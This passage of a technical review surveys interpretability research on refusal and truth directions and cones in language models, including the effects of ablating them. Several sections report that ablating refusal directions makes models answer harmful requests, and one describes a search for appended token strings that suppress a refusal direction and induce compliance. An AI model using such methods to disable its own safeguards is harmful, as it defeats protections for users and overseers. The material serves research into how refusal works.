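Either way, the near-zero cosines reflect the calculation and are not evidence of how the model represents truth. The first basis vector is more informative. Its cosine with the difference in means is up to 0.23, about 13 times the chance level, so the two directions partly overlap.

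This objection doesn't undermine the success rates. In the five-dimensional cone for Gemma 2 9B, only the first basis vector contributes to a direction's cosine with the difference in means. That cosine therefore can't exceed 0.23, which puts every direction in the cone at least 77° away from the difference in means. Ablating these directions still flipped 97.3% of answers on average, so a direction can control the answers without lying close to the difference in means. These cosines don't show whether all the directions act on one underlying direction.

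### A separate cone for each model

In the truth study, Yu and colleagues trained a new cone for every model and never moved a cone from one model to another, although their abstract says that the learned cones "generalize across model architectures". In most cases they couldn't have moved a cone directly, because the models' activations differ in length. Those of Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 entries, for example, and those of Qwen2.5 14B have 5,120. Even if two models have equally long activations, there is no reason for the same entry to have the same meaning in both.

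The search procedure carries over, having found working directions in two model families. This result is useful, but it concerns only the method. In their limitations section, Yu and colleagues describe generalisation across families as an open question.

Transfer between topics within the same model would be easier to test and more revealing. A cone that worked only on the topic it was trained on would be a poor candidate for a general representation of truth. Marks and Tegmark tested single directions for this kind of transfer. Yu and colleagues had statements on three topics, but they don't report training a cone on one and testing it on the other two.

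### Sentiment, toxicity and other concepts

Yu and colleagues looked for cones for truth, sentiment and toxicity, and found them only for truth. They used 10,662 sentences from film reviews for sentiment and a collection of 274,000 toxic and harmless phrases about minority groups for toxicity.

The sentiment search missed even a single working direction and the toxicity search lacked usable targets, so neither failure is good evidence that the concept lacks a cone. The failures do show that the method is less general than its success with refusal and truth might suggest. Refusal ends in a clear choice between refusing and complying, and truth in a choice between "Yes" and "No". It is harder to write a loss function for a quality that runs through a whole text, such as tone.

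*Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* uses a different shape for concepts that have more than two values. It represents each concept as an affine subspace, which is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent that need not pass through zero, and steers by sampling points from it. It evaluates both precision (whether points in the subspace belong to the concept) and recall (whether the subspace covers the whole concept). Tests of concept cones have so far measured only the equivalent of precision, which is whether directions inside the cone work. They give little evidence of how many working directions lie outside it.

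### Later work on refusal

Independent tests of the cone search are scarce. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, reran the search on several Qwen models and found that removing up to five directions together had only slightly more effect than removing one. This result is compatible with a cone in which each direction works on its own, but the experiment didn't test the directions individually.

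Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, asked whether refusal cones carry over between languages. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B with requests in 18 languages. Instead of intervening on the models, they fitted five orthonormal directions to stored activations. Their measure was the margin, meaning how far harmful and harmless requests lie apart along a direction:

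| Model | First direction, English | First direction, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 0.75 |

The margins fell steeply after the first direction. In other languages, the margins for the remaining four directions were close to zero or negative. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that refusal across languages is effectively one-dimensional.

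Their method makes that conclusion likely from the start. Suppose m is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, and the margin along a direction b is b·m. Then any direction orthogonal to m has a margin of zero, however strongly it controls refusal. For orthonormal directions b₁, …, b₅,

(b₁·m)² + … + (b₅·m)² ≤ |m|².

If m has length 10 and the first direction accounts for 9.7 of it, no other direction can have a margin above √(100 − 94.1), or 2.4. Ifebi and colleagues also start the search from a difference in means and penalise any direction whose English margin exceeds that of the one before it. We would therefore expect a steep drop after the first direction whether or not the model has a five-dimensional refusal cone. Their results show that the main English direction separates harmful from harmless requests in many other languages, but hardly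 at all in those with the least training data.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* offers a different kind of support for multiple directions. It computes a separate direction from activations for each of 11 categories of refusal, without a gradient search. The directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were close to orthogonal. That makes them further apart than two random members of a five-dimensional cone, whose average cosine is 0.70. Steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between justified and mistaken refusals. Ablation showed clearer differences between them, since it left several components of refusal in place. The study doesn't test whether mixtures of the 11 directions work, so it doesn't establish that they form a cone. But it does show that the variety of refusal directions isn't just a by-product of gradient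 search.

### Later work on truth

Two studies from 2026 used other methods to measure how many dimensions represent truth or correctness. Vicidomini (2026) compared activations for pairs of statements that differed as little as possible. The signal for truth lay along a single axis for facts that a model had learned well, and it spread over more axes for facts the model had learned less well.

Yu and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions using simple statements that their models nearly always judged correctly, although Vicidomini found a single axis for statements of this kind. Both results can be right, because Vicidomini measured where activations differ, while Yu and colleagues measured which interventions change the answer. The activations for true and false statements may differ a great deal along one axis, while many other directions also affect how later layers process the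 statements.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) studied whether a model's answers to TruthfulQA questions are correct. Steering against a learned direction raised the error rate from 56% to 61%, and steering along it lowered the rate to 52%. Steering along random directions changed the rate by only 0.8 percentage points, and along directions orthogonal to the learned one by 0.3. Yu and colleagues don't report a comparison with random directions, though one would have been especially useful for the lower scores in their table. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 27.1% for Gemma 2 2B comes from the cone and how much from disturbing the model in general.

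The same study then used distributed alignment search to estimate how many dimensions the effect needs. This method learns k directions, swaps the components along them between an activation for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer, and checks whether the prediction flips. Five dimensions or fewer were enough. Like the steering dimensionality of Wang and colleagues, this number counts directions used together, so it is largely unrelated to the dimension of a cone. *The Confidence Manifold* also notes more generally that successful steering shows that a direction matters, but not how many dimensions are involved.

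## Do the directions in a cone work through separate mechanisms?

Every direction in a good cone changes the same behaviour, but two directions may do so by changing separate computations that each lead to a refusal, or by feeding into the same computation. The search for a cone doesn't show which is the case because it scores only the model's output. The right angles between the basis vectors don't show this either.

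### Orthogonal directions can still interact

If r and v are orthogonal, ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged at that point in the model:

r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x − (r·v)(v·x) = r·x

Ablating one direction can change the component along another one layer later, even if the two directions are at right angles. Let v = (1, 0, 0), r = (0, 1, 0) and the activation x = (4, 3, 2), and suppose that the next layer adds max(0, x₁ − 1) to the second coordinate. Without ablation, it adds 3, so the component along r rises from 3 to 6. If we ablate v first, the layer receives (0, 3, 2) and adds nothing, so the component along r stays at 3.

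Even a linear layer could do this by reading along v and writing along r. Real layers are non-linear, so the size of the effect depends on the rest of the activation.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether such interactions occur between refusal directions. They trained a refusal direction constrained to be orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. They then ran the model on 128 harmful instructions and recorded, at every layer, the cosine between the last token's activation and each of the two directions. They repeated the runs while ablating one direction and recorded how the cosine with the other changed.

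Ablating the trained direction lowered the cosine with the difference in means in later layers, and ablating the difference in means lowered the cosine with the trained direction. In two other models, ablating orthogonal refusal directions also strongly affected the difference in means.

A cosine is an imperfect measure here because it also depends on the activation's length. Ablation shortens the activation, which pushes its cosines with all directions orthogonal to the ablated one away from zero. If the activation had a cosine of 0.3 with the ablated direction, its cosines with those orthogonal directions would grow by about 5%. The researchers found that the cosines fell, so this effect can't explain their result.

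### Representational independence

Because orthogonality doesn't prevent interactions, Wollschläger and colleagues defined a stricter condition. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves unchanged how strongly the other is expressed in the activations, as measured by cosine. Let xₗ be the activation at layer l in a normal run, yₗ the activation when v is ablated, and zₗ the activation when r is ablated. The condition is

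cos(xₗ, r) = cos(yₗ, r) and cos(xₗ, v) = cos(zₗ, v)

at every layer in a chosen set. The ablation acts at each layer on activations that earlier ablations have already changed, so the comparison includes effects that build up through the model.

The search can't meet this condition exactly, so the researchers penalise departures from it with an additional loss:

L_ind = average over layers of [(cos(xₗ, r) − cos(yₗ, r))² + (cos(xₗ, v) − cos(zₗ, v))²]

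The first term measures how much ablating v changes the expression of r, and the second measures how much ablating r changes the expression of v. The researchers multiply this loss by 200 before adding it to the others, because squared differences between cosines are small. If one of the cosines changes by 0.1 at every layer, the penalty is 200 × 0.01 = 2, compared with 0.02 for a change of 0.01.

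The search keeps the three original losses, which require the new direction to control refusal without too many side effects, because independence alone would be easy to achieve. If activations have almost no component along a direction, ablating it changes almost nothing, and ablating a second direction probably leaves their cosine similarity with the first near zero.

### Several independent directions, each weaker than the last

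Wollschläger and colleagues began with the difference in means and searched for a refusal direction independent of it. They then searched for another independent of both, and continued until they had five new directions. Results varied a lot from run to run, so they trained five candidates at each stage and kept the one that suppressed refusals best on validation prompts.

The search found directions that were at least approximately independent. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either the difference in means or a direction trained to be independent of it barely changed the other's cosine similarity with the model's activations. Ablating the new directions made the models answer harmful requests significantly more often than ablating random directions did.

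However, the new directions were weaker than the original one. The researchers reported a success rate of roughly 36% for the first new direction, whereas the original difference-in-means direction reached at least 53% in each of their seven models. Success rates declined as the search continued. The models may contain only a few directions that contribute independently to refusal. The search also becomes harder over time, because each new direction has to be independent of all the earlier ones.

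The researchers then ablated several of these directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The success rate rose with each direction they added, and with four directions it was higher than with the difference in means. Further directions added little. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal. Their comparison with difference-in-means directions from different layers supports this only weakly, because those directions may be nearly parallel, and ablating a second one would then remove little more than the first did. A better comparison would be a set of orthogonal refusal directions trained without the independence loss. Winninger's rerun of the cone search comes close to this, and it found that removing extra directions had little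 additional effect. This suggests that the basis vectors of an ordinary cone overlap more in their effects than the independent directions do. But Winninger studied Qwen models, so the difference could also come from the model.

Another experiment tested whether ordinary text can influence an independent direction, since gradient search might find directions that no input would affect. The researchers searched automatically for strings of tokens that make a model comply with a harmful request when appended to it, and they also rewarded strings that suppressed the first independent direction. The resulting strings greatly reduced the activations' cosine similarity with that direction, and the model complied 36% of the time. Text can therefore suppress the direction, but because the search also rewarded compliance, we can't tell how much of the compliance came from suppressing it.

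None of these experiments tested whether a cone's basis vectors are independent. The researchers found the independent directions one at a time and did not report testing mixtures of them. A model could have a five-dimensional refusal cone and five independent refusal directions without the two sets sharing any direction.

### What independence leaves out

Representational independence compares two directions with each other, so it can miss a third direction that both of them affect. For example, suppose a later layer adds the components along b₁ and b₂, and the model refuses if the total exceeds 6. A harmful request has components of 5 and 5, and a harmless one has 0 and 0.

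| Intervention | Component along b₁ | Component along b₂ | Total | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, none | 5 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Harmful request, ablate b₁ | 0 | 5 | 5 | No |
| Harmful request, ablate b₂ | 5 | 0 | 5 | No |
| Harmless request, steer along b₁ with α = 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | Yes |

Ablating either direction leaves the component along the other at 5, so the two don't interact. But both work by changing the same total, which determines whether the model refuses.

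In this model, ablating more directions would also stop more refusals, even though there is only one decision. If another harmful request has components of 9 and 9, ablating b₁ leaves a total of 9, and the model still refuses. Ablating b₂ as well brings the total to 0, so it no longer refuses.

Wollschläger and colleagues also apply the loss only to the first 90% of layers, because applying it too close to the output would constrain the output too much. In Gemma 2 9B, this leaves out about four of the 42 layers. This limit is hard to avoid, because if two directions make the model produce the same refusal, their effects have to meet at or before the output. Independence shows only that the two directions don't affect each other on the way to the output.

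### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals by reason. They studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Their 11 categories include hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions, and "humanizing" questions that treat the model as a person. For each category, they computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

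In Gemma, the cosines between the 11 directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 but varied widely. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine of 0.92, while the direction for incomplete questions had a cosine of 0.13 with the direction for a general set of safety prompts. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because when the researchers recomputed a direction from other prompts in the same category, its cosine with the original was usually above 0.95.

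A cosine of about 0.5 is weaker evidence of a shared refusal component than it looks. Ten of the 11 categories share one pool of harmless prompts, so their directions all start from the same average. If two categories' averages are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average, the three points form an equilateral triangle, so the angle between the directions is 60° and the cosine is exactly 0.5. Two kinds of prompt could therefore produce this value even if they had nothing in common except that they differ from harmless ones.

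The steering results are better evidence of something shared. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma strongly, every direction made it refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. Such extreme results can't distinguish between the directions, because the model refuses nearly everything. At a moderate strength of α = 30, mistaken refusals ranged from 38 to 82%, so the directions clearly differ in how much steering they need. They look more alike if we compare strengths that cause similar numbers of mistaken refusals:

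| Direction | Strength α | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Humanizing questions | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Unsupported requests | 60 | 95% | 69% |

The absolute numbers may not be reliable. The test set is built so that the model wrongly refuses 50% of harmless prompts without steering, but the same table shows refusal rates of only 20 to 29% at the weakest steering strength.

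The reasons the model gave did differ by direction. When the researchers steered Gemma with the humanizing direction on 25 harmful prompts, every refusal cited the model's own limitations, such as being only a text-based AI. With the direction for incomplete questions, 76% of the responses treated the request as unclear. Most safety directions produced mainly refusals on ethical or legal grounds. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where even the humanizing direction most often led to refusals that cited safety.

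### Does one ablation remove every kind of refusal?

Joad and colleagues also ablated each direction and tested the models on refused prompts from all 11 categories. Most single-category directions had little effect on this mixed set. The researchers then computed directions from a mixture of all the categories, and from selected safety prompts in a single dataset. These are the shares of refused prompts that the models answered after ablation:

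| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category, median of 11 | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| One category, best of 11 | 91.8% | 39.8% | 14.1% |
| Equal mixture of all categories, average of five draws | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Selected prompts from one safety dataset | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |

The mixed directions worked much better than the typical single-category direction, and Joad and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared core. Their main table lists even higher success rates of 87.1, 69.5 and 81.1% for the mixed direction. However, according to their appendix, the figure for Qwen comes from the selected safety prompts, and the other two come from the best of five draws of short questions that the models refuse plainly.

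The selected safety prompts did better than the equal mixture in all three models, so mixing the categories can't be the whole explanation. The choice of prompts also matters a lot. In Qwen, five directions produced by the same mixing procedure had success rates ranging from about 17% to 64%.

The researchers looked for the shared core more directly with sparse autoencoders, whose learned directions they call features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that were active more often on refused prompts than on answered ones. Between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists, depending on the layer. The researchers describe these as a common core, with a tail of more specialised features that affect the style of a refusal. On this view, the 11 directions are different mixtures of largely the same features.

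The overlap depends on the length of the lists. Features near the bottom of a list of 1,000 may hardly differ between refused and answered prompts, and most of the categories share their harmless examples. A few of the highest-scoring features also recur across the datasets, which is more convincing, but their meaning is unclear. Automated labelling linked one of them to harmful public messages in the combined data but to unsupported file types in another dataset.

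### Detecting harm and deciding to refuse

Refusing a harmful request involves at least two steps, detecting the harm and declining to help. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found different directions for these two steps in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models. They used activations from the last token of the user's instruction and from the last of the formatting tokens that follow it and mark where the answer should begin.

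The model's mistakes were the most informative cases. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the last formatting token they were more like those for harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the first position therefore mainly reflect whether a request is harmful, and those at the second mainly reflect whether the model will refuse it.

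Zhao and colleagues computed a difference in means at each position and called the results the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the average cosine between them was about 0.1, which is low but still about six times what chance would produce. Steering along either direction could cause refusals. In Llama 3, steering along the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and steering along the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%.

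These results alone would fit a cone. To separate the two directions, the researchers changed what the answer meant. They described a request to the model, asked whether it could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise:

| Intervention | Normal answer | Answer after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, add the harmfulness direction | "No" | Often "Certainly" |
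| Harmless request, add the refusal direction | "No" | Mostly still "No" |
| Harmful request, subtract the harmfulness direction | "Certainly" | Often "No" |
| Harmful request, subtract the refusal direction | "Certainly" | Mostly still "Certainly" |

The harmfulness direction changed how the model classified the request, while the refusal direction pushed it toward a negative answer whatever the question was. A reversed question like this could help determine what the truth cones control and show whether some basis vectors of a refusal cone affect how the model detects harm while others affect its decision to refuse.

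Training can also change whether a model refuses harmful requests while barely changing how it represents harmfulness. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, it began to comply with new ones too. But its activations at the end of the instruction still separated harmful from harmless requests almost as before.

They also report that harmfulness directions vary more between types of risk than refusal directions do. This can be reconciled with the 11 different refusal directions that Joad and colleagues found, because the largest differences among those are between safety refusals and other kinds, such as refusals to answer incomplete questions. Within the safety categories, many cosine similarities are above 0.7.

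### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A model may also decline to answer because it doesn't know. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these refusals with safety refusals. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts: one unanswerable (for instance, because it asked about a fictional person), one unsafe, and a similar counterpart to each that the model should answer.

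Son and colleagues studied three models and a further-trained version of each. At the layer where the directions for the two kinds of refusal agreed most, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79. The equilateral triangle can't explain this agreement, because each kind of refusal has its own harmless prompts. They also report that 92 to 95% of each direction's length lies along their common direction, but this is not additional evidence, because those figures equal the cosine of half the angle between the two directions.

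Probes trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 81 to 86% accuracy. Probes trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They evidently rely on information that is less useful for recognising safety refusals.

Son and colleagues suggest that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason in its last layers. The evidence for a shared direction is good, but the evidence for this order is weaker. They measured the late separation along a direction taken mostly from the final layer, where a separation was most likely to appear. Joad and colleagues changed the stated reason for a refusal by steering at layer 20 of the 42 in Gemma 2 9B, so directions that affect the reason already exist halfway through the model. The model also has to detect that a question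 is unanswerable or unsafe before refusing on those grounds.

### Several causes and one decision

Many of these results would make sense if several causes contributed to a single decision to refuse. Harm, missing knowledge and an unclear question would each have their own direction, and the model would refuse once their total passed a threshold. Steering along any of these directions would raise the total, so each would produce a similar trade-off between justified and mistaken refusals. Ablating one would stop only the refusals that depended on it. The causes could still influence the wording of the refusal.

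In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar arrangement in Llama 3 8B. They analysed how activations changed when they trained the model to refuse more reliably. One dominant direction governed refusal. Smaller directions represented features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories, and they strengthened or weakened the dominant one.

Wollschläger and colleagues cite this study as further evidence of independent refusal directions. Its directions are orthogonal, but they don't seem to be representationally independent, because the smaller ones act partly by changing the dominant one. The study therefore fits the idea of several causes leading to one decision better than the idea of separate mechanisms.

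Two results are harder to reconcile with this account. If every kind of refusal depended on the same decision, ablating the direction for that decision should stop all of them. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the direction derived from selected safety prompts stopped 95.7% of safety refusals but only 25.0% of refusals of humanizing, incomplete, indeterminate or unsupported requests. The gap was much smaller in Qwen, at 92.4% and 75.7%. This direction may represent the detection of harm more than the decision to refuse, or Gemma may use separate mechanisms for the two kinds of refusal.

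The other difficulty for the view that all the causes act through the difference in means is the set of independent directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues. If that view were right, ablating any one cause would weaken the difference in means. Ablating these directions reduces refusals but leaves the difference in means almost unchanged through most of the model. Their effects may still combine along some other direction, or in the last layers, which the measure leaves out. They may also combine while the model is writing its answer, since the researchers measured independence only on the prompt.

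A more direct test would be to ablate two independent directions in separate runs and look for a third direction whose component weakens in both. Researchers could then restore only that component. If the refusals returned in both runs, the two directions would share a later mechanism. If no such third direction existed at any layer before the output, the case for separate mechanisms would be much stronger.

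## Could one underlying direction produce an apparent cone?

The experiments on independence compared refusal directions with one another, so they could miss something that all the directions in a cone share. In the simplest case, later layers would respond to activations along a single read-out direction, and every direction in the cone would work because it has a component along that one. Intervening on any direction in the cone would still change the behaviour, but we could learn little from the cone's dimension about how the model represents the concept.

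### Steering needs only a partial overlap

The following model is an illustration with invented properties. Let w be a direction, and suppose that later layers decide whether to refuse by looking only at the component w·x. Choose N orthonormal vectors that all have the same overlap with w:

w·bᵢ = 1/√N

In two dimensions, these are the vectors 45° to either side of w. A member of their cone with length 1 has the form r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, where no coefficient is negative and the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Its overlap with w is

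w·r = (λ₁ + … + λ_N)/√N.

The sum of the coefficients ranges from 1 at a basis vector to √N at the centre of the cone, so the overlap ranges from 1/√N to 1. Adding αr to an activation raises w·x by α(w·r), so every member of the cone makes refusal more likely, and the effect grows with α. The whole cone therefore passes the steering test, even though only one direction affects the later layers.

| Cone dimension | Overlap of a basis vector with w | Average overlap of a random member with w |
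|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

As a cone's dimension rises, its weakest directions lose much more of their effect than typical ones do. Wollschläger and colleagues found that the weakest directions in their refusal cones deteriorated as they added dimensions. A single read-out direction could produce this kind of decline.

In this model, the cone's largest possible dimension depends on α, the size of the addition. The squared overlaps of orthonormal vectors with w add up to at most 1, so if a direction needs an overlap of at least t to change the behaviour, the cone has at most 1/t² dimensions. This limit is 4 for t = 0.5 and 100 for t = 0.1. Doubling α halves the overlap needed and so quadruples the limit, as long as the larger addition doesn't break the language model.

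Researchers could test this account on cones they have already found. If the basis vectors overlap equally with w, a direction's effect depends only on the sum of its coefficients, so (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and (b₃ + b₄)/√2 should work equally well. If the overlaps differ, the effect on w·x is a weighted sum of the coefficients, with one weight per basis vector. Researchers could estimate these weights from some sampled directions and check whether they predict the results for the rest.

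### Ablation is a harder test

Ablating r changes the component along w to

w·x′ = w·x − (w·r)(r·x).

The effect of ablating r now depends on how much r overlaps with w and how much of the activation lies along r. Suppose a harmful request has the activation x = 10w and the model refuses when w·x is above 5. Then r·x is 10(w·r), and ablating r removes the fraction (w·r)² of the component along w. In a five-dimensional cone, ablating the central direction removes all of this component, but ablating a basis vector removes only a fifth, so the component falls from 10 to 8 and the model still refuses.

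A single read-out direction therefore doesn't automatically produce a cone that passes both tests. This may be one reason Wollschläger and colleagues found it easier to cause refusals than to stop them with the Qwen2.5 cones.

The result is different if activations have a large component that is the same for every input. A second invented model has four basis vectors, each with w·bᵢ = 0.25. Both harmful and harmless requests have a component of 8 along each vector. The model refuses when the component along w is above 1, and this component is 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The parts of w and the activations inside the span of the cone contribute 4 × 0.25 × 8 = 8 to w·x. The parts outside it contribute −6 for harmful requests and −8 for harmless ones.

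If the coefficients of r sum to s, then w·r is 0.25s and r·x is 8s, so ablating r lowers w·x by 2s². In four dimensions, s lies between 1 and 2.

| Direction | s | w·x for a harmful request after ablation | w·x for a harmless request after steering with α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One basis vector | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Equal mixture of two | 1.41 | −2 | 2.8 |
| Equal mixture of three | 1.73 | −4 | 3.5 |
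| Equal mixture of all four | 2 | −6 | 4 |

Ablating any direction in the cone stops the model from refusing the harmful request, and adding it makes the model refuse the harmless one. The model still answers harmless requests after ablation, which moves them from 0 to between −2 and −8. By the usual tests, this is a four-dimensional refusal cone. Yet none of its basis vectors distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, because the component along each is 8 in both cases.

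Ablation works here because it acts as a form of steering. Let μ be the average activation. We can then split ablation into two parts:

x − r(r·x) = [x − r(r·(x − μ))] − r(r·μ)

The part in square brackets removes only this input's difference from the average. The last term subtracts the same vector from every input, which is steering with a negative α. In the example, the entire effect comes from the last term because the bracketed part changes nothing.

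Ablation sets the component along a direction to zero, which is still a value and may be far from the component's usual one. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* raised this objection to ablation in general, and it applies to Yu and colleagues' description of ablation as preventing the model from ever representing a direction. The objection matters more for cones because the search for them rewards any direction whose removal changes the answer.

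Wollschläger and colleagues also set the component to zero, and they report no comparison with setting it to its average. Their retain loss would penalise a direction whose removal damaged ordinary answers, but a constant shift away from refusal wouldn't necessarily damage them. They showed that certain strings of text can suppress the first independent refusal direction, so the activations' component along it varies between inputs. But the component could still have a large average, in which case much of the effect of ablation could come from removing that average.

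### Directions that borrow their effect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a closely related problem with directions found by gradient descent. They studied activation patching, which runs the model on one input but replaces part of its activation with the corresponding part from another input. If a and b are the activations for inputs A and B, patching along a direction v changes b to

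b + (v·a − v·b)v.

Even if this makes the model treat B like A, v may not represent the difference between them. Makelov and colleagues showed that v can be a mixture of two unrelated directions. One has different values for the two inputs but no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The other could affect the output but has the same value for both inputs, so they call it dormant.

For example, suppose the first number in an activation is disconnected and the second is dormant, with a = (4, 0) for input A and b = (0, 0) for input B. The output depends only on the second number, which is 0 for both inputs, so these activations don't explain why the model treats the inputs differently. The component along v = (0.71, 0.71) is 2.83 for A and 0 for B, so patching A's component into b changes b to (2, 2). This turns a difference in the disconnected number into a change in the dormant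 one. The output changes because the second number is now 2, a value neither input produces on its own.

Zero ablation in the second invented model works the same way as patching, except that the component only has to be large and doesn't have to differ between the two inputs.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real model that had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They used distributed alignment search to look for the position of the names in the activations. A single direction in the hidden activations of one MLP appeared to encode this position, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a misleading direction of this kind in experiments on factual recall. This may explain why researchers had been able to change a fact by editing layers where the model didn't seem to store it.

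The second number in the example, y₂, equals half the difference between y₁ + y₂ and y₁ − y₂, where y₁ is the first number. We could therefore also say that the model represents the concept along two directions whose effects normally cancel, and that patching changes only one of them, so they no longer cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this description is mathematically equivalent, but they consider it unlikely because it would require such cancelling pairs in a great many MLPs.

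How much this worry applies to cones depends partly on where researchers look for them. An MLP has many disconnected directions because its hidden layer is usually much wider than the residual stream. If the hidden layer is four times as wide, at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on what the MLP adds. A completely disconnected direction should be rarer in the residual stream, because all later layers can read it. Makelov and colleagues argue that patching there is less prone to the illusion. On the same task, they found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests of its role in the model's computation.

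This is somewhat reassuring, since the cone searches work in the residual stream. But a direction only has to be disconnected from refusal to play this role in a refusal cone. It can still affect other outputs, as long as removing it doesn't raise the retain loss too much.

### More than 800 vectors for writing code

In 2024 a researcher found many orthogonal steering vectors in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a model whose activations have 2,048 entries. The researcher started with a vector of length 7 that made the model answer in Python code when added at layer 8, then trained a second vector, orthogonal to the first, to produce the same activations at layer 16. A third had to be orthogonal to both, and so on.

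The search produced 1,558 vectors before the remaining ones shrank towards zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, usually in Python. Later vectors worked less reliably, and after about the first thousand, most outputs were ordinary refusals or answers in plain text. The researcher also found about 800 vectors for each of two other behaviours, one of which was answering as an alien species.

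It seems unlikely that a small model has 800 separate mechanisms for writing code, so many of these vectors must have something in common. One explanation is that each overlaps slightly with a single direction for code. The squared overlaps of 800 orthogonal directions with that direction can add up to at most 1, so if the overlaps are equal, none can exceed 1/√800, or about 0.035. Vectors with such small overlaps would have to be long to have much effect. These were up to about 20 long, and when the researcher shortened some of them to 7, they stopped working.

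However, an overlap of 0.035 is only 1.6 times the chance level in 2,048 dimensions, which is 0.022. About one in 18 random directions has an overlap that large. If this much overlap were enough to make the model write code, about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should do so, which would be easy to test. The required overlap would be larger if later layers responded to several directions, such as one for each token common in code. With ten such directions, each vector could have an overlap of 0.11 with the space they span.

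The effect of averaging the vectors also argues against a single linear read-out. If 20 vectors each have a component of 0.7 along w, their average does too, so under a linear read-out it should work as well as any one of them. But when the researcher steered with the average of the first 20, the model refused the request as it normally would. The average of 20 orthogonal vectors is √20 times shorter than each vector, and the model produced code again when the researcher scaled averages back up to the original length. The later layers therefore seem to respond to more than one dot product. This evidence comes from a few sampled outputs, though, so it doesn't rule out the linear account.

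A better explanation may be that different additions at layer 8 lead to the same result at layer 16. A follow-up measurement compared the layer-16 activations that different code vectors produced on an unrelated question about feeding a cat. These activations were very similar, whereas those produced by random vectors were not. The search had trained for similarity at layer 16, but here the similarity carried over to a new prompt. Non-linear layers can evidently map many orthogonal inputs to almost the same output.

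The objection to cones can therefore take two forms. The directions may overlap with a common direction at the layer where researchers add them, or they may have no useful overlap there and still converge on a common direction at a later layer. The code vectors fit the second form better. The researcher added these vectors but never ablated them, so the results are not evidence about ablation.

### Can a model's outputs identify a steering vector?

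Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that in general no experiment on outputs can single out one steering vector. (An earlier version of the paper had "Non-Identifiability" in its title.) Their main proof uses a linear approximation. For a small α, steering with v changes the scores of the possible next tokens by approximately

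αJv,

where J is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary and one column for every entry of the activation. It lists how fast each score changes with each entry. The null space of J contains every vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, which means that adding a little of v₀ changes no score. It follows that

J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv

for any number β. If the null space contains even one direction, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect.

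This proof is consistent with the first invented model, in which each basis vector consists of a component along w and a remainder that doesn't affect later layers. The remainders must point in different directions for the basis vectors to be orthogonal, but N remainders need only N − 1 dimensions. A four-dimensional null space would therefore be enough for a five-dimensional steering cone in which every basis vector had exactly the same effect.

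The proof assumes that J has a null space. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an activation of 4,000 entries, J has far more rows than columns, so it could have no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice many directions have almost no effect on the scores, and they use 20 to 25% as a rough figure. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction is undetectable on all prompts only if it is in the null space for each one. They point out that more data doesn't help if all prompts share a null space, but whether prompts do is an empirical question.

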